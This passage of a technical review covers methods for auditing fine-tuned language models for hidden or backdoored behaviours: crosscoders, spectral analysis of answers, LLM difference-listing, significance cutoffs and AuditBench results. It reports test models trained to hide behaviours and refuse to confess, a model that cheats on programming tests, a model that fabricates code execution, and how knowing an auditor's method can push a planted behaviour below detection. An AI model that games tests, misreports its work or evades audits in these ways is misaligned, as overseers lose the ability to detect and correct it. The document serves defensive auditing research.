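The paper's introduction gives accuracies of up to 95% on knowledge unlearning, 85% on benign fine-tuning and 50% on emergent misalignment. Its results sections give different figures, shown here with two baselines. For one baseline, GPT-4o guessed the side effects from the subject of the fine-tuning. The other was random choice.

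| Fine-tuning | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning hazardous knowledge (three models) | 88–96% | 41–47% | 47% |
| Insecure code that caused emergent misalignment | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Ten examples that taught absolute obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary instruction data that weakened safety | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

The range in the first row comes from the paper's chart, although the text gives 98% for the model that the chart shows at 88%. "Accuracy" means the share of real side effects that the method named, so a method that named every possible side effect would score 100%. For unlearning, the paper does not state how many undamaged subjects MNEME also named, so the high score could partly be due to naming many subjects. In the last row, MNEME did slightly worse than GPT-4o's guess, but that guess relied on the topic of the fine-tuning,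 which an auditor might not know.

The misalignment score also depended on knowing the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feature descriptions with a list of misaligned requests and answers, and the score was the share of list entries that matched a strengthened feature. With 114,688 features, some matches could arise by chance. No test used a fine-tune without side effects, which would have shown how often chance matches occur.

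### Comparing models with different architectures

An auditor who can't identify the base model may have to compare the suspect with an unrelated model, whose activations can have a different width and whose tokens may not line up. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapted crosscoders to this case in a research project for Anthropic. Their method matches spans of text and pairs the two models' activations at the last token of each span. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the activation at "1989" is paired with the one at "9". The method aligned over 99% of test passages.

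An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because they reduce the error for both models. The researchers therefore divided the dictionary in advance. Of its 131,072 features, 5% were reserved for reconstructing one model, 5% for the other, and 90% for both. On artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts unique to one model, but it usually produced more false positives too.

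They applied it to two pairs of models: Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. They tested the most promising features by strengthening or suppressing them while the model answered questions:

- Suppressing a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda. The DeepSeek model had a similar feature.
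- Strengthening a feature for American exceptionalism made Llama assert that the United States was superior to other countries. Suppressing it had no clear effect.
- Suppressing a copyright feature made GPT-OSS attempt song lyrics it would normally refuse to reproduce, though it mostly invented them. Strengthening the feature made it refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

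The researchers were already looking for political features because of the refusals Rager and colleagues had found. They did not expect the copyright feature, so it is better evidence for open-ended discovery than the political features are.

To check that a feature was specific to one model, they used a separately trained linear map to translate its direction into the other model's activations. They then strengthened the feature in both models and had a language model rate how differently the two behaved, from 1 to 5. All the features above scored 5, but so did features for hiking trails, leap years and the web framework Django, so a top score does not show that a difference matters.

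The two exclusive sets for Qwen and Llama contained over 9,000 interpretable features, so finding the important ones took considerable filtering. A Claude model flagged 602 as potentially important, but most of those concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many had close equivalents in the other model's exclusive set, and both models handled requests on these subjects similarly. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) therefore presents the method as a screening tool.

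Narrow features also appeared less reliably than broad ones. Across five training runs with different settings, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times, while separate features for Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared only twice each. If a feature has an independent 40% chance of appearing in each run, it has a 78% chance of appearing at least once in three runs.

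The method may be less useful when the base model is available. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which earlier researchers had also reported. Jacob and Santiago describe a similar problem, in which features exclusive to one model often resemble those exclusive to the other.

### Spectral analysis of answers

The calculations behind PCA can also be applied to the models' answers. In *PromptSplit*, Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026) give two models prompts from the same distribution and look for kinds of prompt that the models answer differently. An embedding model converts each prompt and each answer into a vector. The method then multiplies every coordinate of the prompt vector by every coordinate of the answer vector to form a joint vector φ. Two joint vectors are similar only if both the prompts and the answers are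 similar.

For each model, the method averages φφᵀ over all the pairs to obtain a matrix C, which is a covariance matrix without centring. It then finds the leading directions of

C_suspect − ηC_base,

where η sets how much of the base model's pattern to subtract. This resembles contrastive PCA with the base model's answers as the background. A direction with a large positive eigenvalue represents a combination of prompt and answer that is more common in the suspect model.

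Lotfian and colleagues compared Qwen 3 with Gemma 3 on 20,000 factual questions. One leading direction grouped questions about who played a character, which Qwen repeatedly answered with "Morgan Freeman". Another grouped questions about American presidents, which Qwen usually answered with "Franklin D. Roosevelt". The method therefore identified both the prompts and what was odd about the answers.

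Pairing every coordinate of one 512-dimensional embedding with every coordinate of another gives 262,144 products, too many for a direct calculation. An exact alternative uses a matrix whose size depends on the number of prompts, but it took 15 minutes for 10,000 prompts. Randomly projecting the joint vectors onto 3,000 dimensions cut the time to under three minutes, and 30,000 prompts took about three and a half minutes.

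Rare topics remain a problem. Each joint vector has a length of one, so the eigenvalues of each matrix add up to 1. If 2% of prompts are on-topic and the suspect model gives them all the same new answer, the eigenvalue is at most about 0.02. If fine-tuning raised the rate of some answer by only 8 percentage points, roughly the increase in vulnerable code that CrowdStrike measured, the eigenvalue falls to about 0.0016. The embedding must also capture the difference, but one designed for general text may place secure and vulnerable code close together.

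The controlled tests were easier than this. In one, the researchers changed the images paired with 10 of 20 prompts, and the method identified all 10. The method has not yet been tested on a hidden behaviour that affects only a few prompts in a thousand.

### Having a language model list the differences

A language model can compare answers without embeddings of whole prompt–answer pairs. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected both models' answers to 1,000 WildChat prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar differences. A language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the suspect model gives harmful advice".

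The study compared this with a sparse-feature method that passes both models' answers through a third "reader" model and selects the reader's features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. These features describe the text of the answers, not the suspect model's internal activations, so the study does not compare answer-based methods with crosscoders.

The researchers then tested every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. They measured frequency, the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared, and accuracy, how often it appeared more strongly in the predicted model. The two methods scored similarly on both.

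Both methods found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful answers. Where this hypothesis applied, it always identified the responsible model correctly, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Only the language model's list included the most obvious change, a drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

The two methods differed mainly in how they described what they found. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model identified more tables in one version's answers, while the sparse features picked out the vertical bars and hyphens that form a table. A count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The broader description is easier for an auditor to use, though individual symbols could matter if the hidden behaviour involves a particular string.

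Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman. Both correctly reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed, but this was only a side effect. The researchers later checked the answers and found that none stated the assumption. Few of the prompts called for it, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

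Comparing the probabilities that two models give to words falls between comparing sparse features and comparing answers. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) does this with existing text instead of generated answers. It combines a 768-number embedding of each word in context with the probability each model gives the word. A sparse autoencoder then groups similar cases, and the method keeps the groups where the models' probabilities clearly differ. The groups can be very specific, such as archaic spellings that a larger model predicts better. This method could reveal a preference too weak to appear in sampled answers, but only if the text contains suitable words in suitable contexts.

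### Costs and blind spots

For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three high-end GPUs to record activations and another day on one GPU to train a crosscoder. Describing and checking the features then took about 500,000 queries to a Claude model. Kempf and colleagues' baseline needed two sets of 1,000 answers, one comparison for each pair of answers and a summary for each cluster. It also works on models available only through an online service, but not if the owner has withdrawn the base model.

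A dictionary can't reveal a change that it never learned to represent. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders left about 18% of the variance unexplained, while the shift in the running example accounts for only about 0.05%. Training can also stop a dictionary from keeping features for rare subjects. A feature that stays inactive for 10 million tokens counts as "dead", and an extra term in the training loss then pushes it towards whatever the dictionary currently reconstructs badly. If a subject appears less than once every 10 million tokens, the dictionary could repeatedly lose the feature for that subject.

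Adding more text on a subject gives a dictionary more detailed features for it, but the auditor has to guess the subject first. Broad synthetic prompts are a reasonable compromise, and they help with answers too. Without prompts close to the topic, answers may show nothing, but a dictionary may still pick up leakage on unrelated text if the leakage is strong or common enough to learn.

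## Checking a lead and interpreting an empty result

Some topic will always rank first, even when the model has no hidden behaviour. Before reporting that topic, an auditor has to check that its rank is not due to chance or harmless fine-tuning.

### How high a score has to be

If the scores of ordinary prompt groups follow a normal distribution, 5% of them are above z = 1.645, the cutoff that Haselhorst and colleagues use. About 26 of their 518 groups would pass it by chance.

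An auditor who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of groups. Each group then has about a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, which corresponds to a cutoff of about 3.7. The table applies this to four published scores.

| Prompt group | Suspect model | z-score | Groups expected to score this high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
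| Harry Potter | Voldemort quotations | 6.06 | less than 0.000001 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics | Qwen2.5 | 5.01 | 0.0001 |
| Obsession with another franchise | Voldemort quotations | 2.74 | 1.6 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics | DeepSeek | 1.76 | 20 |

The scores of 6.06 and 5.01 pass easily, while 2.74 and 1.76 fail. The Qwen result is less secure than it looks, because the paper's other cosine figure for the same group, 3.60, narrowly misses the cutoff. Both of its ℓ2 figures pass, even at the cutoff of 3.9 that an auditor needs when trying two scores per group.

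These calculations depend on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least reliable. If the scores followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, the cutoff would be about 7.5, and even 6.06 would fall below it. The permutation test described earlier does not assume a normal distribution.

A cutoff of 3.7 may also be too strict for an auditor who only wants leads to follow up. For exploratory work, *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results that pass. With 518 groups and a limit of 5%, a score of 2.74 passes only if at least 32 groups score that high. Raising the limit to 20% lowers that number to eight.

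Following up a lead is statistically easier than finding it. If the auditor picks one group and tests it again on new prompts, there is only one comparison, so the cutoff returns to 1.645. But harmless drift will reappear on the new prompts, so getting the same result again rules out only chance.

### Clean models, second seeds and unrelated pairs

The most informative control is a model fine-tuned in the same way without the hidden behaviour. The developers of activation-matched fine-tuning trained the clean model mentioned earlier with the same pipeline as their test models. Its distances were much smaller overall. The four groups with the highest z-scores had little in common, and their scores were about what the top four of more than 500 groups would reach by chance.

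A second random seed changed the prompts used for matching, and three of the four groups dropped substantially. One of these was the group that had ranked first, requests to translate charged content. But prompts claiming that another AI had given a full answer scored highly, and so did prompts about Steve Jobs.

Rerunning the matching with a second seed helps remove chance results, but not harmless drift, because the suspect model is the same both times. A clean model can reveal that drift, but a single one provides only one example. If the suspect's top score exceeds those of 19 comparable clean models, the p-value is 0.05, because a clean suspect would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. Few auditors can afford 19 full fine-tunes, and most don't know the developer's training recipe. Fine-tuning the base model on public instruction data is a rougher substitute.

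An unrelated pair of models can test a narrower explanation. The Llama 2 control for the Qwen result counts against the idea that instruction tuning always changes how a model handles Chinese politics. But one pair from an American company cannot show whether Qwen's developer trained the model to censor the subject or only included more Chinese political text.

### Asking both models fresh questions

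Activation scores show where two models differ, but the auditor also needs to see the difference in their answers. Haselhorst and colleagues outline a procedure for this but have not tested it. A language model proposes a trigger, then writes prompts that contain it ("confirmers") and similar prompts that don't ("decoys"). The proposal gains support if the confirmers score higher than the decoys and also produce a consistent behaviour. The researchers consider either result alone weak evidence.

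The person or model judging the answers should not know which model wrote them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) shows a language model about 20 pairs of answers and asks it to propose a difference. A second language model then reads the proposed difference, a new prompt and one answer, and rates on a scale from 0 to 100 which model the answer better matches. Because the test uses new prompts, a difference that existed only in the original pairs should fail it.

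Smaller differences need more answers to detect. If the suspect names Fanta in five of ten answers and the base model names it in none, the one-sided probability of a split this extreme is below 2% if both models are equally likely to name it. If fine-tuning had instead raised the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%, the difference CrowdStrike measured between prompts, the auditor would need about 410 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

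When the auditor can't say in advance what to count, an embedding model can turn each answer into a vector. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses such vectors to calculate a p-value and an effect size, which measures how far the answers moved. An auditor should report both, because with enough answers even a trivial change in style becomes statistically significant.

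Limited-parameter fine-tuning is useful when a lead suggests a behaviour but not its trigger. Other behaviours can serve as controls when no clean model is available. Kane and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier large-scale search had found that this model sometimes claimed to have run code when it had not, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With only 5% of the adapter's parameters trained on examples, the model fabricated code execution at 64% of the level it reached with all of them trained, compared with 0% for the other two behaviours.

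Some behaviours may be easier to learn than others, and dividing by the fully trained level only partly corrects for that. In a separate experiment, all five of the researchers' own test models had difficulty learning to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so in secret. The researchers have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour.

### The behavioural shift test

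Checking results repeatedly and stopping once they become significant produces too many false alarms. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this with a test that remains valid whenever the auditor stops. It works like a series of bets:

1. Choose a scoring function that rates any answer from 0 to 1, for example by toxicity.
2. Give the same prompt to both models. Let b be the score of the base model's answer and b′ the score of the suspect model's.
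3. Start with an imaginary stake of 1, and after each prompt multiply it by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.
4. Retrain φ on the results so far, then continue with new prompts.
5. Report a change if the stake reaches 20.

The function φ is a small neural network that learns which scores are more typical of the base model. Its outputs stay between −½ and ½, so the stake cannot become negative. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, no choice of φ can make the stake grow on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the scores differ enough for the stake to grow by 3% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 100 prompts.

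ε is a tolerance. Setting it to zero tests for any change in the scores, while a larger value allows for a harmless change. An auditor could base ε on the difference that a clean fine-tune produces.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three chat models and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also compared Llama 3 with a different model that translates better, and the test detected the difference in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

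The researchers say the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. If only 2% of prompts are on-topic, the auditor may need at least 50 times as many. The test also needs a scoring function, so somebody has to know what kind of behaviour to measure. A lead can supply both the topic and a guess at the behaviour, so the test is better suited to confirming leads than to finding them. An auditor who checks ten leads should raise the target from 20 to 200, which takes about 1.8 times as many prompts.

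### A real difference may be an accident

One difference in the AuditBench models was real but unintended. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. In about 20% of the transcripts, the suspect model continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with one method.

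The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers found this by looking at the data. Better statistics on the original models would have confirmed the behaviour without revealing that it was a mistake. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate of the behaviour in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives.

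The censorship result needs the same caution. Haselhorst and colleagues accept that their comparison cannot establish intent, but they write in an appendix that the score gives high confidence that Qwen's developer deliberately trained the behaviour in. The control supports only the first statement. An arbitrary trigger string would be better evidence of intent, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, but the auditor would first have to find it.

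Whether a difference is harmful is a separate judgement that depends on where people use the model. A preference for Fanta hardly matters in a coding assistant but could mislead customers of a shopping service.

### Whether leads help an auditor

AuditBench tests whether an auditor who receives evidence can work out what the hidden behaviour is. Its 56 main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each of the 14 behaviours, using every combination of two choices:

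- **Learning the behaviour.** Half the models learned from transcripts that demonstrated it. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents that described it.
- **Learning not to confess.** Half learned by imitating answers that revealed nothing. The other half used a method called KTO, which also penalises answers that confess.

The investigator is Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. By default it can set system prompts, send messages and hold conversations with the suspect model. It makes its ten predictions after writing 25,000 tokens. The researchers audited each model 16 times in each of 13 configurations, which were the default alone and the default plus each of 12 tools in turn.

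| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Default conversation | 35.5% |
| Forcing the opening words of an answer, having the model write the user's message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Forced openings, with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| User messages, with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Plain-text continuation, with scaffolding | 58.0% |

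The other four tools also used the suspect model's activations. They were a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations).

Scaffolding made the biggest difference. With a scaffolded tool, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. Without scaffolding, the investigator has to think of each input itself. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used that tool.

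The average also hides large differences between models. Scaffolded text continuation succeeded in 83% to 87% of audits of models trained on documents. For models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat the default by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool that works well on one kind of test model may therefore be almost useless on another.

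Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model, despite some individual successes. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 audits by default, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with scaffolded text continuation. The autoencoder's features pointed to regulation and criticism of government.

Other audits failed even though the tool had produced useful evidence. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which the investigator mistook for flattery. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often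 as those without them.

This is a concern for principal components, norms and centroids, because their output is even harder to interpret than a list of features. None of the 12 tools compared the suspect model with its base, so AuditBench does not show whether a ranked list of topics would help. The results do suggest turning each lead into a batch of varied questions instead of handing the investigator a list of scores. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which gave Petri auditors different resources for testing coding agents, also concludes that what an auditor finds can depend on the context it receives.

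The success rates are generous in that an investigator succeeds with one correct prediction out of ten, whereas in a real audit nobody would tell the investigator which one was correct. Talaei and colleagues scored vague conclusions more strictly, giving no credit for ones such as "the model seems biased". AuditBench also contains no clean models, so it does not measure how often an investigator would report a behaviour that isn't there.

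Small differences between tools deserve little weight. When Shenoy and colleagues tested the introspection adapter, it scored 59%, six points more than the next best tool. In the current version of AuditBench, which has corrected training data, the best tool scores 58.0%. The adapter's advantage may therefore have largely disappeared, although its own score might also change on the corrected models.

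### What an empty result rules out

Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". A clean result can still rule something out if the auditor knows what the method would have detected. If a behaviour does not appear in n independent answers, its rate on similar prompts is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 answers, that limit is 1%.

The running example gives comparable limits for the activation methods. The table assumes 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 prompts, 20 on-topic prompts and a required detection probability of 95%. For the norm and centroid methods, it also assumes that the auditor has placed the on-topic prompts in one group and uses a cutoff of 3.7.

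| Method | What an empty result makes unlikely | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | A shift well above 10σ | A rarer shift, or one that ranks below harmless drift |
| Average squared norm of a group | A shift above about 10.5σ | A change in a group that mixes several subjects |
| Group centroid | A shift above about 5σ | Changes that cancel within the group |
| Average difference on unrelated text | Narrow fine-tuning on unmixed data | A behaviour trained alongside ordinary text |
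| Logit amplification | A change that leaks into the probabilities on the prompts tried | A trigger that leaves other answers untouched |
| Largest directions in the weights | A large change that the auditor can translate or activate | A small component, or one with no clear meaning |
| Sparse dictionary | A change common enough for the dictionary to learn | A rare subject that lost its feature |
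| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Possibly the particular behaviours tested | Every behaviour without a set of examples |

The 5σ limit for centroids applies only when there is no harmless drift. If the squared length of the drift varies between topics by 100σ², as in the earlier example, the limit rises to about 23σ. None of the three activation limits holds if the pool contains no on-topic prompts. The table omits introspection adapters because they tend to report some behaviour even when none exists, so they rarely give an empty result.

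AuditBench gives a rough idea of how much an empty result should reassure an auditor. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the auditor never raises a false alarm. An empty result from a method that finds 87% of hidden behaviours lowers the probability that the model has one from 10% to about 1.5%. If the method finds 22%, the probability falls only to 8%. Running a second method helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest, since both may fail for the same reason, such as a missing topic.

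Someone who knows the auditor's method can make an empty result more likely. Haselhorst and colleagues tested evasion on their Voldemort model. At one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, with a z-score of 1.64. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, even though the weakened behaviour still appeared on 48% of the prompts that should trigger it.

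### A worked audit

Suppose a company wants to use an 8-billion-parameter chat model that someone fine-tuned from a known base. The results below are invented, but the methods are ordered by the access and resources they require.

1. **Answers only.** The auditor sends 1,000 varied prompts to both models and has a language model list the differences. The suspect's answers are shorter, and nothing else stands out. The auditor also has the suspect continue several hundred varied fragments of plain text, because this did best on AuditBench. A few continuations mention soft drinks.
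2. **Both sets of weights, with little computing.** The auditor averages the activation differences over the first few tokens of unrelated text and amplifies the logits from vague openings. Both produce words about food, which is too general to report.
3. **One pass over a prompt pool.** The auditor records activations for 518 groups of 20 prompts and compares the centroids. Soft drinks score 5.2, tax 4.4 and bare numbers 4.0. The auditor also runs PCA on the food and drink prompts alone, where any shift on soft drinks is less rare.
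4. **Short training runs.** The auditor matches a reference model to the suspect twice, with different seeds. Tax falls to 1.1 on the second run. The auditor then fine-tunes the base model on public instruction data as a clean control. Bare numbers score 3.9 there too, while soft drinks score 0.6.
5. **Fresh questions.** Both models answer 200 new questions about soft drinks. The suspect recommends Fanta in 34 answers and the base model in six, a difference far too large to be chance. On 200 decoy questions about tea and coffee, neither model mentions it more than twice.

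The auditor can now report that the suspect model recommends Fanta in about 17% of its answers about soft drinks, compared with 3% for its base model. To find out why, the company would have to ask whoever fine-tuned the model or see the training data.

If no group had passed in step 3 or 4, the next options would take more time and computing power. One run of limited-parameter fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter model took Kane and colleagues 14 to 89 minutes on one high-end GPU, and the auditor would need several runs for each behaviour the company feared. A crosscoder would take days of GPU time, and the auditor would then have to read a long list of features. The company might reasonably do that work before using the model to give medical advice, but not before using it to sort support tickets.
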